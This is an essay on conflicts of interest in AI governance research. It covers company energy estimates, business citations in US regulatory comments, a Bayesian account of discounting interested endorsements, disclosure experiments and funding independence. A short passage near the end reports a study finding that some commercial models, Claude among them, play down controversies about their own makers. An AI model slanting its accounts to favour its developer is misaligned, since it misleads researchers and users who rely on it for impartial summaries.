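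Only someone with Google's records could have made this correction with confidence, but it also suited Google. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Google had wanted Timnit Gebru to withdraw, repeated the mistaken estimate, and Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's decision, helped write the correction. However, the outsiders had gone wrong partly because Google's original paper did not make the use of small models obvious. Patterson and colleagues recommended that developers measure energy use and publish it with their research. Outsiders would then not have to reconstruct it, and would depend less on company authors.

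The second case concerns the electricity needed to answer a question. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), all at Google, found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. In 2023 an outsider had estimated about 3 watt-hours for a prompt to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. In early 2025 Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query. That June Sam Altman gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours without explaining what it included.

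Outsiders had therefore come close to the companies' figures before the companies published them. But another outside method gave 1.8 to 7 watt-hours for a short answer, and legislators had no good way to tell which estimate to believe. The figures also cover different products and do not all count the same things.

Google's data added details outsiders could not observe, such as the power drawn by idle machines kept ready for surges in demand. A narrower method, which mainly counts the chips actively running the model, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Google published the higher figure, which is some evidence of good faith. Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, pointed out that the company did not report how energy use varied between prompts, so readers could not tell how long a typical answer was.

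The timing of the publication is more troubling. Elsworth and colleagues reported that energy use per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, so the median prompt must have used about 8 watt-hours in 2024. Google did not publish that figure then, perhaps because it was still building its measuring system, but the public got a number only after it had become flattering. The outside estimate of 3 watt-hours now looks far too high, but it may have been too low for Google's product in 2024.

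### Research that used no private information

Much company governance research contains no measurements like these. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, classifies the ways people misuse AI that generates text, images, sound and video. It draws on academic literature and about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The classification is useful, but a university team could have collected the same reports, so access is no reason to prefer company authors for this work. The researchers' experience may have helped them interpret the incidents, though readers cannot see where it did. Comparing the incidents with misuse Google had detected on its own products would have given readers information they could not get elsewhere.

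Clark's 2021 paper with Jess Whittlestone is harder to reconcile with his later position. Whittlestone and Clark argued that AI's policy challenges were "not inherently illegible", because the field constantly publishes tests, datasets and papers that governments could track. They blamed governments for gathering information too slowly and irregularly. If they were right, the third premise describes a gap that governments could have narrowed by hiring people to do the measuring.

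Public sources may be less adequate now than in 2024, when Brundage saw no large gap between what AI could do inside the companies and what the public could use. *The Closing Window* says governments now need to know about some abilities, such as automating AI research, before a developer builds a system that has them. The compulsory reports it recommends could provide that information without giving companies a role in writing the rules. But officials would still have to know what to ask for, and existing tests often miss important abilities.

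### Companies' part in the scarcity

Companies cause part of the shortage of information by requiring nondisclosure agreements, controlling publication and limiting outsiders' access to data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a world where only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private.

They accept the second premise because they think companies are often the first to notice harm. But their examples show that a company can know about a harm for years without telling anyone. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung damage in their workers, and Exxon's scientists made accurate climate predictions in the late 1970s. Neither disclosed what it had found. Giving companies a role in writing the rules because they have exclusive information would give them another reason to withhold it.

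The companies' best reply is that security and privacy justify some of the secrecy. Records of misuse contain people's private conversations, and a full account of how a safeguard fails could help attackers. Brundage thought nobody had yet worked out how a company could prove that its systems were safe without exposing valuable and potentially dangerous technology. He compared the problem to verifying arms control agreements.

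This reply is convincing for working attack methods and users' messages. It is much weaker for total energy use, the cost of safety tests or the number of incidents of each kind, where the main reason for secrecy is usually commercial. In 2022 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. Its later case reports are helpful, but cases chosen by the company cannot show how common each kind of misuse is. Companies can also share data without publishing all of it. Elsworth and colleagues mention that Mistral worked with the French environmental agency and a consulting firm on a peer-reviewed assessment of one of its models.

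A reason that justifies not publishing information may not justify withholding it from a regulator. Coglianese and colleagues conclude that regulators should be able to keep some of their dealings with companies private, because regulators learn more that way. However, critics and competitors cannot correct false statements made in those private dealings.

Coglianese and colleagues also compare companies' silence to a collective action problem. An industry avoids regulation if all its members keep quiet about a harm, but a single company may gain by speaking. For instance, if one AI developer told a regulator that a safeguard was too expensive, a competitor that already used the safeguard would have reason to disagree. Regulators who talk to several companies separately are therefore in a better position than those who rely on one.

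### What businesses put in their public comments

The citation counts by Tran and colleagues also bear on the access argument, because they show how much published evidence companies gave US regulators. The comments came from 40 dockets at ten federal agencies. A docket is the public file an agency keeps for a proposed rule or a request for information. All 40 were closely related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance.

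The dockets received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed near-copies from mass campaigns, supplementary attachments and files without readable text. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

The researchers then had a Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract each citation and the sentence it supported. They tested the model on 101 comments they had marked by hand. It found between 81% and 90% of the items, depending on the type, and about four in five of those it extracted were correct. The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. They used simple rules for most of the sources, and classified the rest with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and by hand. They checked 623 of Claude's classifications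 and found that 620 were right.

Finally, they compared commenters statistically, adjusting for the length of each comment and for differences between organizations and between dockets. The table gives the number of citations relative to a business comment of the same length.

| Commenter | Citations (business = 1) |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 |
| Businesses | 1.00 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
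| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 |
| Universities | 2.40 |

A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, and a university comment of the same length would contain nine or ten. Businesses mostly cited websites, and the gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often.

Tran and colleagues found that about 16% of the research businesses cited came from their own organization, compared with 40% for universities, although their discussion says that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

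These results count against the claim that companies give regulators fuller evidence than anyone else does, at least in public comments. They don't show whether companies supply facts that nobody else has, because such facts often have no published source to cite. If a developer wrote that its last round of safety tests had taken six weeks and cost $2 million, it would tell the regulator something valuable without citing a source. Companies may also leave the formal evidence to their trade associations.

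Tran and colleagues interpret the low counts as a sign that businesses rely on their status and experience instead of outside evidence. They may be right, but counting citations cannot distinguish a first-hand fact from an unsupported claim. They also did not examine how commenters used each source or whether the evidence affected regulators. A better test of the access argument would be to mark every statement that only the commenter could have known, then check whether it came with a figure and a method.

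### Supplying facts and recommending policy

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An honest broker widens a decision maker's range of choices, while an issue advocate narrows it toward a preferred policy. Clark called Anthropic an honest broker, but he acted as both in the same interview with Axios. After speaking about passing on information, he listed measures he considered essential, including clear rules on copyright in AI training, more money for government standards and testing, and a right to know when one is talking to an AI.

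None of those requests depended on a fact that only Anthropic had. Clark's copyright request was only for clarity, but a company that trains models on other people's writing has an obvious stake in what the rule is. His knowledge of unreleased models gave his opinion on copyright no extra weight.

The same problem affects the access argument in general. Regulators need facts that companies have, so it would be a mistake to exclude company researchers from supplying them. But it does not follow that regulators need companies' advice on what to do with those facts. Company researchers can report how often a safeguard fails, but deciding whether it fails rarely enough for release requires a judgment about how much risk the public should bear, and building the model does not make anyone an authority on that.

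Of the technical knowledge insiders have, knowing which rules are workable comes closest to justifying a policy recommendation, but it can still leave several rules open. Suppose a bill gives developers 24 hours to report an incident in full, and an insider knows that most investigations take a week. The insider could recommend a longer deadline, which would suit the employer. But legislators who knew this might prefer a brief notice within 24 hours and a full report later. Cost estimates require particular care because companies have an incentive to overstate them.

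*Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai 2016) gives the best reason not to limit companies to supplying facts. Information is expensive to produce, and companies pay for it partly because it helps them influence regulation. If regulators shut out that influence, they may lose some of the information. According to a response by the law professor Wendy Wagner, Tai would drop some of the limits on industry's input outside the formal comment process so that regulators could learn more from companies.

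His objection is weaker for facts that AI developers collect anyway, such as computing costs, test results and records of misuse, because a law could require developers to report them. It is stronger for studies that a company has no business reason to carry out, such as long-term research on how a model affects its users. Even then, a regulator could consider a company's recommendation and give it only as much weight as the evidence supports.

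Another argument for letting insiders recommend policy is that some of their knowledge is a skill they can't write down in a report. But they keep that skill when they change jobs, so governments and nonprofits can hire them for it. Fortune (2026) reported that Brundage had founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of the leading developers. Much of his judgment about how such companies work will still hold after his inside information goes out of date.

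The claim that insiders can change their own company mostly supports employing them, since they can improve its safety tests without recommending any law. Outsiders sometimes change companies too. Whittlestone and Clark recount that IBM updated its facial analysis software after an outside project, Gender Shades, found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types.

Anthropic has partly separated research from advocacy. Its institute does research, while a public policy team under Sarah Heck promotes the company's positions on subjects such as export controls and transparency. But staff from across the company helped develop the institute's agenda, and research can favor a policy through its choice of facts even if it doesn't recommend that policy. The agenda includes uncomfortable subjects, such as job losses and whether AI makes surveillance cheaper, but no question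 about copyright in training data. It also includes the question of which tools would let people outside the leading companies study how the public uses AI. If the institute finds good tools, outsiders will depend less on companies for their facts.

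## How far to discount interested research, and what safeguards help

A legislator who reads a paper by a company researcher can check some of its claims but must take others on trust. An author's financial interest has no bearing on whether a checkable argument is valid. For example, the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers derives a condition under which a company does better by maintaining its safety spending. All three authors worked at OpenAI, but it would be a fallacy to reject the result for that reason, because anyone can repeat the algebra.

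Outsiders can't repeat Google's measurement of the electricity used by a typical Gemini prompt. They have to judge how likely Google would be to publish the figure if it were misleading, and the company's interest affects that judgment.

Most policy papers mix reasoning that readers can check with claims about costs, customers or unreleased models. Even a sound argument can leave out the best alternative, so an author's interest in the outcome is also a reason to look for missing options in a paper with no mistakes.

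### What an endorsement is worth

The right discount depends on how often the author would endorse a bad rule. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise:

odds after the endorsement = odds before it × (chance of endorsement if the rule is good ÷ chance of endorsement if the rule is bad)

Suppose a legislator thinks a proposed rule is as likely to be good as bad, then learns that someone has endorsed it. The table uses invented figures to show how much each of three different endorsements should change the legislator's estimate.

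| Who endorses the rule | Share of good rules they would endorse | Share of bad rules they would endorse | Probability that the rule is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Company author, when the rule suits the employer | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Company author, when the rule goes against the employer's interest | 40% | 5% | 89% |

The percentages in the last column can be worked out from an example with 100 good rules and 100 bad ones. The independent expert endorses 80 good rules and 20 bad ones, so 80% of the rules the expert endorses are good. The author whose proposals are convenient endorses 80 good rules and 60 bad ones, so only 57% of the rules that author endorses (80 out of 140) are good.

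This author recognizes good rules as often as the independent expert does, and may be sincere. The endorsement is weak evidence because the author would probably have endorsed a bad rule too. But it is still evidence, so a legislator who ignored it completely would make a small mistake.

Nobody has measured how much company funding affects the findings of AI governance research. Other fields offer little guidance, because the effect is modest in drug trials but was very large in reviews of passive smoking.

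A long list of authors does not necessarily make a paper more credible. Colleagues who own the same shares do not form their opinions independently, so the fifth name adds much less than the first. Even if they did, endorsements from five company authors would count for only slightly more than one from an independent expert.

A proposal is most likely to be sound when it goes against the company's interest, because an author has little reason to recommend a bad rule that also hurts their employer. But a company may accept a visible loss in return for a hidden gain. The rule might hurt its rivals more, prevent a stricter rule, or improve the company's reputation shortly before it sells shares.

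Suppose the legislator sees a one-in-five chance that the company has a hidden gain from the rule, and thinks the author would in that case endorse it as readily as a rule that openly suited the employer. The overall chance of an endorsement is then 48% for a good rule and 16% for a bad one, and the probability that an endorsed rule is good drops from 89% to 75%. If the hidden gain were certain, it would drop to 57%. The legislator should therefore find out what the rule would cost the company's rivals before giving the company credit for a sacrifice.

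### Critics with something to gain

The same arithmetic applies to objections. If an independent expert objects to 80% of bad rules and 20% of good ones, an objection lowers the probability that a rule is good from 50% to 20%. A critic who would lose money under the rule might object to 80% of bad rules and 60% of good ones, in which case an objection lowers the probability only to 43%.

Investors in AI startups, developers of open-weight models and rivals of the company that proposed a rule may all gain if the rule fails. Wei and colleagues report that two of their experts independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but his later opinion deserves to be discounted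 because the change matched his new interest.

A critic's conflict of interest is a reason to discount only the claims that readers must take on trust. Sara Hooker worked for Cohere when she criticized compute thresholds, but anyone can look up the leaderboard scores she cited. She also proposed using a risk index to select models for scrutiny. That index might have selected Cohere's own models, so her proposal deserves some of the extra credit owed to proposals that go against the proposer's interests.

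Both sides of the argument also pay for advocacy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), the billionaire-backed group Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation. Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action, which opposes that group, a second $20 million in July, bringing its total to $40 million. Anthropic said Public First Action could use the money only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. That restriction has limited effect because a gift for one purpose can free other money for another. Advocates who depend on either side's donors have an interest in keeping those donors.

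### How much authors disclose

Readers can't discount an interest they don't know about, so journals ask authors to disclose their interests. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, from January 2026, shows how often authors fail to do so. The researchers took 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for authors who had worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft during the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

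Most of the articles with such ties did not disclose them. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Editors with ties to the companies handled 35% of the articles that had academic editors, and none of those articles disclosed the editors' ties.

Some of these ties may be slight, since the most common was past collaboration and the researchers also counted money from a company whose products the article didn't discuss. But public records miss many ties. Compared with editors' own CVs, they showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor, and the search could not detect share ownership.

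*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* examines the employers that authors list on their papers. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, 27.65% had at least one author from industry. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. Only 2.7% of the papers had no academic authors, so most industry papers were written jointly with universities.

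The count misses grants, consulting and shares. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the conferences and journals in the sample, did not require authors to submit a conflict-of-interest statement. The study suggests adding a checkbox and a short description to the submission form.

Neither study examined governance papers, so the percentages may not apply to this field. Company researchers usually list their employer, so their papers are most likely to omit shareholdings, past jobs and the funding of outside co-authors.

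### When disclosure backfires

Even a complete disclosure can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details. The experimenters assigned 147 students to be advisors or estimators. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisors could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for an estimator.

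Some advisors earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The others earned more when it was too high, and only some of their estimators learned about this conflict. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Advisor gains from accuracy | Advisor gains from high guesses, no disclosure | Advisor gains from high guesses, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
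| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

After disclosure, advisors with a conflict raised their suggestions by another $4. Cain and his co-authors suggest that the advisors may have felt free to exaggerate because the estimator had been warned, or may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

Estimators moved further from the advice after the warning, but only by about $2.50, a change too small to be statistically reliable. Their average guess was close to the true value, but partly by luck, since people without a conflict tended to guess too low. Individual guesses were often far off, so the typical error grew. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisors earned more, although both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

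A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four real houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisors with a conflict of interest suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict was not disclosed and $255,394 when it was.

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisors have a reputation to protect or when the people they advise can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Many of the advisors knew the narrow range that contained the true value and gave a figure outside it, whereas a biased doctor usually believes the advice they give. Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the argument is a good one, and readers can check it against the designs of the experiments.

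AI governance research falls somewhere between the two sets of experiments. A policy researcher publishes under their own name for years and so has more to lose than a student advising a stranger about a jar of coins. But a biased recommendation is hard to expose, because there is no direct way to check whether, for example, a licensing agency was the right answer.

### Whether readers use what they learn

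Disclosure also depends on readers adjusting their judgment, and experts often don't. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a randomized trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Only some reviewers received the authors' full conflict-of-interest forms. The forms had no effect on any of the quality ratings, according to the summary in John (2019), *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, even though reviewers considered conflicts important and believed they could correct for them.

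Doctors reacted in much the same way. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious drug no less reliable when they learned that industry had funded it. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts of interest greatly changed general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

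UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that a journal's reviewers ignored disclosure forms because nobody had told them how to use the information. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix this. Three of its authors worked for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers and governments. The paper's disclosure names the recommendations that could bring Irregular more business, including standards for security testing and protocols for auditing AI companies. It also says that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper.

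RAND, where several of the other authors worked, gave this statement to reviewers who had no financial interest in the outcome. It asked them whether the methods could have favored the authors with conflicts and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues say that informing reviewers about conflicts sharpens their scrutiny, but John and colleagues found the opposite. RAND's specific questions might still work better than a form without instructions, and another randomized trial could test this.

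AI companies could easily disclose which of a paper's proposals would help them and how. "The author works at OpenAI" leaves the reader to work that out. A checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) would fill other gaps by asking about past and present funding, free computing power or access to models, jobs, shares and relatives who work for companies with an interest in language models. Authors must report these ties whether or not they believe the ties affected the research. This is sensible because people who are biased without knowing it would otherwise leave out the ties that matter most.

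### Independent funding

Funding from a disinterested source removes part of the conflict, while disclosure only reports it. It also has stronger experimental support, because auditors in Gujarat became more truthful under a system that included central payment. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors, along with public investment in computing power and government expertise.

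In AI governance, it is becoming harder to tell which funding is independent. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated in March 2026, before Anthropic went public, that these pledges could be worth $37.8 billion. That was nearly ten times the total that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had ever given away. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

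Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the 2026 version, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might do these reviews. Even if such a nonprofit owns no Anthropic shares, its budget may still rise and fall with the share price.

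Karnofsky's ties show how closely the field's funders and companies are connected. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic to work on safety planning.

Nonprofits differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their employees. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety and two other nonprofits had no published policy on donations from these companies' employees.

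METR's rule removes the most direct financial pressure, but it can't remove a shared worldview. Many people at AI safety nonprofits already agree with Anthropic's staff about which dangers matter most, and large donations would help that view spread. Groups that want to halt AI development would probably receive little. Government grants would help balance this, though they bring political pressures.

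### Access for outside researchers

Independent funding is of limited use to researchers who can't get a company's data. Access to the data lets them test the company's factual claims, so readers have to take less on trust. But the company may still supply an unrepresentative sample or change its product during the study.

Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election shows how research can go wrong even when it is preregistered. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on the platform during the study period. The published research did not mention these measures, so reviewers could not take them into account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to putting air filters on factories only while measuring their pollution.

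An AI company could tighten a model's safeguards while outsiders test it. Testers would have a better chance of noticing if they could see a log of changes and repeat their tests later without warning the company. A legal right to data would also help, because a company can withdraw voluntary access from researchers whose findings it dislikes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues regard the EU's Digital Services Act as a start for online platforms.

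Many outside researchers now also depend on AI companies for the models they use to sort and summarize documents. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some commercial models play down controversies about the companies that made them. Anthropic's Claude models often favored Anthropic, though they sometimes disclosed the conflict of interest. The study found no evidence that models from Alibaba, Meta or Google favored their makers. It advises researchers to use models from several companies, or no models at all, on politically sensitive subjects. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to classify research by OpenAI and its competitors. Sorting papers into topics leaves less room for favoritism than describing a scandal does, but a second company's model would have been a useful check.

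### Limits on moving between company and regulator

An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to offend it. Wei and colleagues recount that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The sequence doesn't prove the aide arranged this, but it shows why outsiders worry. One expert predicted that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules.

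A waiting period before officials can take industry jobs makes those jobs less valuable as a reward for leniency. It works only if someone enforces it, and one academic told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to review conflicts properly. A long waiting period could also deter the people governments need, those who understand the technology. Higher public salaries would reduce this problem, but governments could hardly match an award of company shares.

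Waiting periods also do not address shares that a former company employee keeps after entering government. That would take a separate rule requiring the employee to sell the shares or stay out of related decisions. Companies can also pay for technical staff in government offices without anyone moving between company and government jobs. Nor do waiting periods cover researchers who stay at a company and publish advice for legislators.

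### Co-authorship with outsiders

An outside co-author can point out a missing alternative, challenge a convenient assumption or refuse to put their name on the paper. Co-authorship may therefore correct selective arguments, which disclosure does not. But a company can choose outsiders who already agree with it, and their names may then lead readers to trust the paper more than they should.

The terms of a collaboration matter more than the number of authors. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) studied how a company put AI rules into practice, and its first author was the company's AI governance officer. A senior researcher from outside the company reviewed the design. The company could check the manuscript for confidential information but could not edit or block the findings. AI developers could easily offer the same terms for governance research, though the outside researcher would also need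 to see the underlying data.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes a much larger version of this safeguard. NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, would organize expert agreement on policy, drawing on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments and organizations nominate that panel's authors, who debate the evidence over many meetings, submit drafts to outside reviewers and record disagreements. The panel also publishes a detailed conflict-of-interest policy.

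Such a process would make it harder for one company's researchers to control the conclusion, but it would be less effective against an interest that most participants share. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS relies heavily on AI industry funding and that industry is well represented in its leadership. He thinks the conference could handle these conflicts in much the same way as those in peer review, where a reviewer with ties to a paper's authors can step aside. But companies employ, fund or collaborate with many of the field's leading experts, so there may be too few others to replace those who step aside.
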